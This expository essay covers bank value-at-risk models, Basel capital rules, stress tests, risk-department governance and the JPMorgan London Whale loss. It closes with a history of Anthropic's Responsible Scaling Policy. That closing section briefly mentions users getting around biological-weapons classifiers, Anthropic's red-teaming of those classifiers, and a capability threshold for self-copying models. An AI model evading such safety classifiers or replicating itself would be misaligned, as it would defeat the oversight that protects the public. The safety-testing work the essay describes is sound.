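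An accurate 99 per cent model should produce exceptions that are rare and unrelated to each other. If they cluster, the model has not adjusted to a change in markets. Berkowitz and O'Brien checked whether a better forecast had been possible by comparing the banks' models with a GARCH model, a standard formula that predicts the next day's volatility from recent results and gives the latest ones the most weight. The GARCH model used only each bank's past daily profits and losses. During those three months, its VaR was 80 to 250 per cent above the average of the previous three months at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' own figures ranged from 20 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher.

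Over the whole period the simple model also gave lower VaRs on average, and its largest misses were no worse. This is a poor result for the banks, whose models tracked thousands of risk factors and used data on their current holdings. Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank answered the question in the paper's title with "very inaccurate!" in his comments on it (2001).

Regulation was partly responsible. Manganelli blamed some of the overstatement on supervisors' one-sided penalties, and Jorion points out that the Basel rules excluded models that respond quickly to market changes, because they required at least a year of data. Even the standard RiskMetrics model did not comply, because it gave recent days too much weight.

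### Do shared VaR limits force banks to sell together?

One advantage of a slow model is that it does not force a bank to sell quickly. After 1998 several writers blamed VaR limits for forcing such sales. Suppose ten banks each hold the $100 million portfolio, with a daily volatility of 1 per cent and a VaR limit of $2.33 million. A shock raises volatility to 1.25 per cent. Each bank's VaR rises to $2.91 million, and it must sell $20 million of assets to return to its limit. Together the banks sell $200 million, which pushes prices down and volatility up to, say, 1.5 per cent. Each bank can now hold only $66.7 million, so the ten must sell another $133 million. *The Economist* argued in June 1999 that something like this had happened in the autumn of 1998.

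The argument holds only if most banks start with similar positions. If some have to sell what others have to buy, they can trade with each other with little effect on prices. Banks keep their positions secret, so Jorion looked for indirect evidence in the quarterly filings of eleven American banking groups. These groups accounted for more than 90 per cent of all American banks' capital requirements for trading risk. If they held similar positions, their capital requirements should have risen and fallen together, and so should their trading revenues.

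Different banking groups' capital requirements mostly did not move together, and neither did their trading revenues. Between 1998 and 2003, the average correlation between changes in two groups' capital requirements was −0.033, and only one of the 55 pairs had a correlation statistically different from zero. For trading revenues from 1995 to 2003, the average was 0.163. In bonds and other interest-rate products, where many people thought banks had copied LTCM's trades, it was only 0.069. The main exception was JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, the pair with the largest trading businesses. Their revenues had a correlation of 0.709, and together they held almost 70 per cent of the sample's trading assets.

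Jorion's conclusion that the selling-spiral argument has no empirical support seems too strong for the data. The sample leaves out hedge funds and the big Wall Street securities firms. Quarterly figures can hide a few weeks of forced selling, and, as Jorion acknowledges, the period was too short to test whether correlations rise in extreme markets. The eleven groups' total capital requirement rose by only 4.5 per cent in the third quarter of 1998, but he accepts that this could mean volatility rose while banks cut their positions, as the critics alleged.

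The capital requirement is also a poor way to detect the effect of trading limits. It normally follows the 60-day average of VaR, so if VaR doubles overnight, the requirement rises by less than 2 per cent the next day, whereas an internal limit on the day's VaR takes effect at once. However, the daily figures from 1998 provide little evidence for the critics' argument. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that correlations between the six banks' daily results were mostly below 0.2, even from August to October. The correlations roughly doubled when they measured results over five days. The banks' VaRs moved in opposite directions as often as they moved together.

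Forced selling can happen without VaR, when lenders demand more collateral after prices fall or traders follow their own rules for cutting losses. It is therefore hard to say how much of the selling in 1998 would have happened without VaR limits.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

The next crisis, in the summer of 2007, was a much harder test. The American market for mortgage securities seized up, and banks' third-quarter reports contained an unusual number of exceptions. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* gives the figures for UBS, Credit Suisse and Bear Stearns, and *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, from the trade magazine *Risk*, adds those for Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. The last column of the table assumes 63 trading days in a quarter.

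| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions reported | Expected in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

UBS had not had any exceptions since 1998, yet according to Jorion it lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007 alone. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had significantly underestimated its losses. Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk*, citing *Risk*'s annual survey, reports that most large banks' VaR rose sharply in 2008 but exceptions still soared.

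Lehman's three exceptions were about as many as an accurate model would produce, but the bank went bankrupt in September 2008. UBS had by far the most exceptions and survived, with help from the Swiss state. Another article in *Risk*, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that supervisors could not use exceptions to predict which banks would fail. A backtest checks a model of daily trading results, but a bank can also fail because its loans go bad or its lenders want their money back.

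*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses confidential daily figures from five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and average VaR was roughly twice what their results justified. During the crisis, exceptions occurred on between 2.7 and 4 per cent of days at three banks, 5 per cent at another and 10 per cent at the worst. Ten per cent is 25 exceptions in a 250-day year, and the Basel backtest puts a bank in the red zone at ten.

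Over the whole period, however, O'Brien and Szerszen found that the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from the intended 1 per cent. The models had overstated risk in the calm years and understated it in the crisis, so too few exceptions in one period offset too many in the other. A supervisor who only counted exceptions over many years would have passed those four banks' models. Tests for whether exceptions clustered in time rejected the models of all five banks.

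The way banks calculated VaR explains the delay. Three of the five banks used plain historical simulation, and the banks' price histories covered about three years on average. With a history that long, a 99 per cent VaR doesn't move much until several very bad days have been added. Banks also added new data about a month late on average. VaR therefore took months to reflect the crisis, and at the two worst banks it hardly did.

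The banks' VaRs moved closely together during the crisis, as the critics had predicted, but O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this to a slow upward drift that all the banks shared. They doubt that such a gradual change could set off a selling spiral. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin also found that large financial firms' VaR lags market volatility, but argued that using it to manage risk still leads firms to take more risk in calm times and less in bad ones.

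Regulators thus had to choose between a VaR that adjusts quickly and one that adjusts slowly. The quick one is more accurate, but it raises capital requirements just when banks are short of capital. The slow one avoids that sudden increase but leaves banks with too little capital at the start of a crisis.

### From stressed VaR to the new trading rules

In its first fix, in July 2009, the Basel Committee kept VaR and added a second version, stressed VaR. This applies the price changes of a 12-month period of severe losses, such as 2007–08, to the bank's current portfolio. Banks had to hold capital for both figures, each with its own multiplier of at least 3. Suppose the $100 million portfolio has a daily volatility of 1 per cent now and 2 per cent under the stress period's price changes. The bank must hold $22.1 million for ordinary VaR, as before, and another $44.1 million for stressed VaR,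 for a total of $66.2 million.

This eases the dilemma. If current volatility doubles to 2 per cent and stays there, the total rises by a third to $88.3 million, whereas under the 1996 rule it would have doubled. The bank has to hold much more capital in good times, so it needs relatively little extra in bad ones. But stressed VaR is still a quantile, so like VaR it doesn't measure the size of losses beyond that quantile, and it can still penalise diversification.

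In May 2012 the committee proposed replacing both figures with expected shortfall, as part of its fundamental review of the trading book. It published the final standard in January 2016 and a revised one in January 2019. Banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall over the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, again using prices from a period of stress.

Setting expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent keeps it close to 99 per cent VaR for ordinary portfolios. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.338 times the standard deviation and VaR is 2.326 times. For the $100 million portfolio, the one-day figures are $2.34 million and $2.33 million. The two measures differ more when extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies, as they are for the trader who sells crash insurance.

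The standard also replaced the assumption that a bank can exit any position in ten days with periods ranging from 10 days for the most easily traded assets to 120 days for some complex credit products. By the square-root shortcut, a position with a 120-day period needs about 3.5 times as much capital as one with the same daily risk and a 10-day period. Supervisors now approve models desk by desk, so a bad model at one desk no longer disqualifies the whole bank, and good results at other desks no longer conceal it.

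The standard still uses VaR in two places. One is the separate capital charge for defaults, which banks with their own models must calculate using a one-year VaR at 99.9 per cent. The textbook argument that VaR can penalise diversification uses defaulting bonds as its example, so the committee has kept VaR where that argument is strongest. At 99.9 per cent, however, the two bonds in the example no longer cause the problem, because each has a VaR of 100 and the pair has a VaR of 200, which is no more than the sum of the two.

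Backtests still use VaR. A desk loses permission to use its model if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions (days when the loss exceeds VaR) at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level. Counting exceptions is simpler than checking expected shortfall, which requires comparing a predicted average loss with an actual one. The worst 2.5 per cent of 250 trading days is only about six days, so one extreme loss can change the average substantially.

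O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall from the banks' past results to test how well it would have worked. The estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis, but imprecise and too low during it. Expected shortfall depends on the losses for which there is the least data, so a bank can adopt a better definition of risk and still get the number badly wrong.

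### Fourteen years of postponement

Under the 2016 standard, countries were to apply the new rules from January 2019. The committee later moved the date to January 2022, and then to January 2023 because of the pandemic. It also softened the rules in a 2019 revision, which it estimated would raise trading capital by about 22 per cent on average, compared with about 40 per cent under the 2016 version.

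Canada, Japan and Switzerland have put their versions into force. The largest Western trading centres have taken longer:

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| European Union | Applied most of the final Basel reforms in January 2025 but postponed the trading rules, first to 2026 and then to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Announced in July 2025 a delay to January 2028 for banks' own trading models |
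| United States | Proposed rules in July 2023 and had not settled the final version by August 2025 |

Each delay gave other jurisdictions a reason to wait. Banks in London, Paris and New York trade in the same markets, and European officials did not want their banks to hold more capital than American competitors. The 1991 talks between bank and securities regulators had failed over a similar problem. Even if the EU meets its date, more than 14 years will have passed since the committee's proposal and 27 since Artzner and colleagues published their conditions.

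### Stress tests and permission to pay dividends

While the reform of trading capital dragged on, supervisors adopted a different kind of measure, the stress test, within months. The supervisor describes a bad scenario and calculates how much capital each bank would have left at the end of it, without having to assign the scenario a probability. The test covers loans as well as trading, and the results are comparable because every bank faces the same scenario.

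Stress tests have a sound mathematical basis. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent risk measure is equivalent to choosing a set of scenarios and taking the highest expected loss among them. Within any one scenario, the expected loss on two combined portfolios is the sum of their separate expected losses. The measured risk of the combination therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two portfolios' separate risks.

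The Federal Reserve and other American agencies ran the first large public stress test in early 2009, on the 19 biggest banking groups. In the harsher of their two scenarios, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent in 2009 and 10.3 per cent in 2010, and house prices fell by 22 per cent in the first year. The agencies estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over the two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Publishing each bank's results helped to restore confidence, because investors had been unable to tell which banks were in danger. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, which was higher than in the harsher scenario.

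From 2011 the Federal Reserve used annual tests to decide whether large banks could pay dividends and buy back their own shares. In March 2014 it rejected the plan of Zions, a Utah bank, because Zions' main capital ratio would have fallen below the required 5 per cent in the test scenario.

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve's stress test has set a capital buffer for each bank. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 11 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are) and falls by 3.5 percentage points, to 7.5 per cent, at the worst point of the scenario. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends, here 0.5 points, to get a buffer of 4 per cent. The bank must hold this buffer on top of the general minimum of 4.5 per cent, so it needs 8.5 per cent in total, and the largest banks need a further surcharge. If its actual ratio drops below the total, the bank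 may keep operating, but automatic restrictions apply to its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The rule therefore works partly as a capital requirement and partly as an approval gate for payouts.

A stress test covers only the risks its designers thought of and were willing to include. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test, with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent in the adverse scenario. Three months later the French and Belgian governments had to break it up after lenders, worried about its holdings of southern European government debt, stopped funding it. The test had measured losses of capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was a shortage of cash.

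Banks can also adapt to a test if they know its details, so the Federal Reserve long kept the details of its loss models secret. As a result, banks could not check the calculations that determined their dividends, and banking groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments on each year's scenarios in advance, which would make it easier to find errors and to prepare for the test.

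## Risk officers, model approval and the London Whale loss

A VaR limit constrains traders only if someone who does not share in their profits measures the risk, notices a breach and can order them to sell. Banks built risk departments to do this from the 1990s, and regulators made parts of this compulsory after the 2008 crisis. JPMorgan Chase was the successor to the bank that had popularised VaR, and it had a reputation for quality risk management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. In 2012 one of its units lost $6.2 billion, after breaching its risk limits more than 330 times in four months.

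### Who enforces a limit

Banks divide risk management among three groups. The trading desks take risks and have to stay within their limits. A separate risk department calculates the risk, proposes limits and reports breaches. Internal audit periodically checks that both follow the rules and reports to the board's audit committee. The risk department's pay and promotions also have to be independent of the desks. If the head of a desk decides a risk manager's bonus, the risk manager has a reason to accept the desk's view of its own risk.

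The chief risk officer runs the risk department. Histories of the profession usually name James Lam, who joined the finance company GE Capital in 1993, as the first. A 2014 Federal Reserve rule requires the chief risk officer of a large American bank to report to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The officer can therefore go to the committee if the chief executive overrules a warning. The committee approves the bank's risk policies, and it must have an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm.

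Banks also need a procedure for breaches. When a desk's VaR rises above its limit, the risk department notifies the head of the desk and the managers who signed the limit. The desk must then sell some of its holdings or ask for a temporary increase in the limit, giving a reason, a new ceiling and an expiry date. Large or repeated breaches go to the chief risk officer and eventually the board.

Temporary increases in a risk limit are reasonable in principle, because a rushed sale can cost more than the risk it removes. But if managers approve every request, the limit only generates reports, and the firm is back at the second stage of adoption.

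### 330 breaches in four months

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London staff also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened to this portfolio in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

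At the end of 2011, management told the office to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones that were meant to offset them. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Its positions were so large that traders elsewhere nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of the men behind them, the London Whale.

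Several of the bank's risk measures rose sharply in those months:

| Measure | Result in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | Above the office's limit and the whole bank's limit in January | A temporary increase in the limit, then a new model |
| Sensitivity to a small change in credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) | Twice the limit in January, more than 1,000 per cent over it by mid-April | Staff argued that the measure was out of date, and trading went on |
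| Comprehensive Risk Measure, an estimate of the loss in an extremely bad year | $6.3 billion | The office's head of market risk said the figures looked like "garbage" |

The $6.3 billion estimate was far higher than earlier results, which was a reason to investigate. Its closeness to the eventual loss does not show that the measure was accurate, because it estimated a loss that the bank should exceed only once in a thousand years. The estimate had reached only the first two stages of adoption. Staff had calculated it and sent it to managers, but the bank had no rule for how to respond to a figure of that size.

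The 330 breaches average about four per trading day, which is possible because a single portfolio can be over several limits at once. Roughly half came in April. On 23 March, Ina Drew, who headed the office, had ordered the traders to stop trading, so many of the later breaches must have come from positions the bank already held and could not sell quickly. The breaches in January and February are therefore more damaging evidence, because the portfolio was much smaller then and the bank could have reduced it at a lower cost.

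Few people in the office could insist on this. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012, when it gave the job to Irvin Goldman, its former head of strategy, who had no background in risk management. Its risk committee met only three times in 2011, and all its regular attendees worked for the office. JPMorgan as a whole had the structure that regulators recommend, but it was weakest in the unit taking the risk.

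### How the new VaR model won approval

In mid-January the credit portfolio pushed the whole bank over its 95 per cent VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Senior executives learned from one notice of the breach that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent. They therefore knew that the new model would bring the bank back under its limit without the sale of any position.

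The new model came into use on 27 January, and the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. Its usual limit was $95 million, so the office went from over the limit to under it while holding essentially the same positions.

JPMorgan's rules required an independent Model Review Group to approve the VaR model before the office could use it. According to the bank's final report on the losses, from January 2013, the mathematician in the office who built the model had never built a VaR model before. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers noticed this and considered it prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. They also accepted the office's explanation that it lacked the data for more than a limited backtest.

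One of the spreadsheets contained an arithmetical mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed in percentage terms, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations give

10 ÷ 105 = 9.5 per cent (correct)

10 ÷ 210 = 4.8 per cent (in the spreadsheet)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its true size. The bank concluded that the mistake had probably halved the model's volatility estimate. With an error of this size, a desk with a $2.33 million VaR limit and 1 per cent daily volatility could hold $200 million of assets instead of $100 million. Its reported VaR would be at the limit, while its true VaR would be $4.65 million.

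The office also pressed the reviewers to approve the model before the temporary limit expired, and one of its staff wrote in an e-mail to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's report found some evidence that the reviewers rushed their work as a result and may have become more willing to overlook the practical problems.

The office had a reason to change models, since its staff believed the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and many banks' VaR figures had been too high in calm periods. But a firm that has just breached its limit should be especially careful about adopting a model that removes the breach. It could run the old and new models side by side for several months and apply the limit to the higher figure.

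### The restatement of 10 May 2012

On 13 April JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million, almost unchanged from $69 million the quarter before. It did not mention that the model had changed. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. Investors who compared the first two figures would have concluded that the risk was stable, but measured with the old model it had nearly doubled. The Congressional Research Service recorded concern that the change had left investors without adequate information about the bank's risks.

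The same day, according to the SEC, the bank announced a trading loss of about $2 billion since the start of April and said its disclosure controls were effective, an assurance it later withdrew. The traders had been valuing their own positions at favourable prices, and the small group responsible for checking those valuations had let them. In July the bank cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct the prices. The mispricing had also affected risk management, because a limit on losses does not work if the traders can decide how large the loss is.

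JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July, called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. The final report in January 2013 also found that Dimon, the chief executive, could have done more to test what his staff told him. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, objected that the reviewers themselves described their views on Dimon as consistent with conclusions he had already reached. A senior executive of the bank led the review, so it was not independent in the sense used for the fourth stage. Its account of the spreadsheet is more credible than its verdict on Dimon, because the bank had nothing to gain from inventing such an embarrassing mistake.

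Outside supervision had not worked much better. The OCC, which supervises national banks, received notices of the breaches and the model change, and the Senate investigators criticised it for not following up. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the British regulator.

### What the 2011 guidance required

Supervisors had published advice on exactly this kind of failure nine months before the new model came into use. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. Model risk is the danger of losses from a model that is wrong, or from using a sound model for something it does not suit. The guidance asked banks for four main things:

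- **An inventory.** The bank keeps a list of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired, with the purpose and known weaknesses of each.
- **Validation.** Independent reviewers check the model's theory and data, monitor whether it works as intended and analyse its results, for example with a backtest.
- **Effective challenge.** Informed and objective people criticise the model and can get it changed.
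- **Approval before use.** The bank validates a model before relying on it. If it has to use a model early, it limits the use and tells the users about the weaknesses.

Effective challenge is the most demanding of these because it depends on the people as well as the procedure. According to the guidance, reviewers need incentives to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to have them corrected. An AI company's safety committee would need all three as well. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were a hazard, but they lacked the influence, or the will, to make the office fix the problem before it used the model.

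The bank had completed most of the steps on the list, at least formally. It had a separate review group, a written approval and a plan for improvements, so a supervisor checking only whether the documents existed could have passed the model. SR 11-7 also warned that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to error.

### The 2026 replacement and generative AI

On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 after fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies kept validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities, but ask each bank to adapt them to its size and the risks of its models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

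The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets no longer counts. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it used statistical theory, but the 2012 error was in simple arithmetic inside the model. A bank that read the exclusion too broadly could therefore fail to check such a step.

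The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications therefore cannot look to the guidance for how to validate it, although it could for a statistical formula that estimates loan defaults. Banks must still manage the risks of excluded tools, and a footnote in the guidance, quoted in the software vendor Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, leaves each bank's own risk management to determine the right controls. American Banker published criticism that this leaves bankers to resolve many questions about AI themselves.

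The agencies promised to ask banks and others for information on how banks use AI, but on 9 July 2026 CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The delay matters because the usual validation methods are hard to apply to AI systems. A validator can compare a VaR figure with the next day's loss, but a loan application may have no single correct summary to compare with a language model's.

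The new text also has less force. The OCC states that the text sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG points out that they can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 11-7 was not law either, but banks generally treated it as a requirement because examiners used it to judge them. American supervisors have moved model validation further from the fifth stage on the scale of adoption.

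### Do stronger risk departments reduce risk?

One company's failure cannot show whether risk departments generally work. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of just over 70 large listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk department was, based mainly on the following questions:

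- Does the bank have a chief risk officer, and is that person an executive officer?
- Is the chief risk officer among the five best-paid executives, and how does the pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Does the board's risk committee include an independent director with banking experience, and does it meet more often than those of other banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli included pay as a rough measure of influence. They assumed that a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is harder to ignore than one who earns a tenth as much.

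The main measure of risk was expected shortfall, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). Banks with a higher index before the crisis had smaller falls on their worst days during it, fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the whole period, banks with a higher index in one year had lower risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

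These results may not mean that a strong risk department makes a bank safer. Cautious directors might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the bank would have been safer even without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in caution between banks. They also measured the index a year before the outcome. But a bank that gets a more cautious chief executive may strengthen its risk department and sell its riskiest assets at about the same time, and neither method fully separates the department's effect from the chief executive's.

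Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The same doubt about causation applies, but the finding makes it less likely that the job title alone matters.

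An index of this kind also covers risk management only at the top of a bank. JPMorgan had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee throughout 2012, but no one could have inferred from this that the investment office's own risk committee had met only three times in the previous year.

### Numbers that decide and numbers that start a discussion

Anette Mikes, who studies accounting and risk management, examined how risk staff used their figures. For *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), between 2001 and 2010 she studied two banks in detail and did 53 more interviews at five others. She found two approaches, which she calls calculative cultures.

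Under quantitative enthusiasm, risk staff believed that their models captured the bank's real risks well enough to decide how much capital a business received and how to judge its managers. They also tried to measure more kinds of risk. Under quantitative scepticism, risk staff treated the figures as signs of a trend, gave more weight to experienced judgement, and told senior managers about possible future events that the models left out.

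Suppose a desk's VaR rises by 25%. An enthusiast might charge the desk for 25% more capital and let its managers decide whether the business is still worthwhile. This is quick and treats every desk alike, but it misses risks that the model leaves out. A sceptic would ask the managers what had changed and what could go wrong next. This can catch risks the model omits, but it depends on the risk officer's skill and standing, and outsiders will find it hard to check the officer's judgement.

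Mikes's research shows that banks under similar regulation can use the same kinds of figure very differently, but seven banks are too few to establish which approach leads to smaller losses. The London Whale case also suggests that distrusting numbers does not by itself protect a bank. Staff were sceptical of their models, and they used that scepticism to dismiss the $6.3 billion estimate and end the discussion.

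Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a more general criticism in *The risk management of nothing* (2009). He argued that firms had modelled risk management on financial auditing and had come to value what they could document above all else. A department could then meet its own standards by producing complete records of its limits, approvals and controls, even if nobody used them to question a dangerous strategy. Power also objected to treating a firm's appetite for risk as a single amount that the board fixes in advance. He thought it should emerge from continuing argument within the firm about values as well as figures.

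Power's essay is an argument about how organisations behave and does not measure how common the problem is. JPMorgan is still a good example of it, since staff logged the breaches, sent the notices and filed the model's approval while the portfolio tripled in size. But the Senate investigators needed those records to establish who had known about the breaches and when.

In 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Some small banks had presumably been doing so for the sake of compliance, which is the kind of habit Power describes.

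## Anthropic: from safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. Under this Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reached certain levels of dangerous ability needed stronger safeguards before the company could train it further or release it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these fixed rules with regular Risk Reports, in which it judges how much risk its models pose with their safeguards in place. In November 2026 it determined that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but by then meeting the threshold no longer automatically required the company to stop.

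| Version | What Anthropic measured | What crossing a threshold required | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Results on tests chosen in advance | A higher safety level with stricter safeguards | Management, using tests the board was to approve in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whether a model was far enough below each threshold, judged from all the evidence | Stricter safeguards before training or release could go on | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
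| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | The risk that remains across all its models | Planned safeguards and a published explanation, with a delay only in certain competitive situations | The same two people, plus the board and an outside trust if the case relies on competitors being as risky |

### Versions 1 and 2: from fixed tests to an argument

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely open, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

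Anthropic repeated its tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. It also repeated them after three months of other improvements. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so a model that passed one round should still have been below the threshold at the next.

Anthropic's public record of updates to the policy includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic reported that one round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and staff had not designed the tests in one field to show the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months and dropped the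 numerical buffer.

Anthropic loosened its limits after breaching them, which invites suspicion just as it would at a bank, but its reasons were credible. The breaches were small, the short deadlines had led to rushed testing, and nobody could predict a model's future abilities well enough to make a sixfold buffer meaningful.

Version 2.0 also stopped tying thresholds to tests chosen in advance. Staff now had to argue in a Capability Report, using all the evidence, that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. A separate Safeguards Report covered the protections. This change let Anthropic use better tests as soon as they existed, but outsiders could no longer tell from a score what the company had to do.

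Anthropic also changed the thresholds. Version 1.0 required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running automatically, but version 2.0 required only further testing. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

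### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include controls against model theft. They also include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers.

Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the later rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the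 time the trials ended.

This is good evidence for the third stage of adoption. The rule predated the result and led Anthropic to build and run expensive protections, at a cost it calls reasonable. But in the same month, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward, because the standard became easier to meet just as it began to apply.

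### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this unconditional promise. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made for a weak public case.
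- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research institute RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

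These reasons stem from a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances. The careful one also can no longer do safety research on the best models.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.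 Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that the company may also pause whenever it sees fit.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replaces the old requirements. It lists public goals with target dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers that matched everything outside researchers found through its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison with reward programmes it ran between April and September. Such a specific goal is easy to check, but missing it would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model.

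Critics saw version 3.0 as a retreat. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin put it on a list of decisions that made him doubt Anthropic's priorities, because it dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, a blogger who follows the company closely, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei answered with his own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including support for California's Senate Bill 53, very aggressive biological filtering and a delay to the model Mythos.

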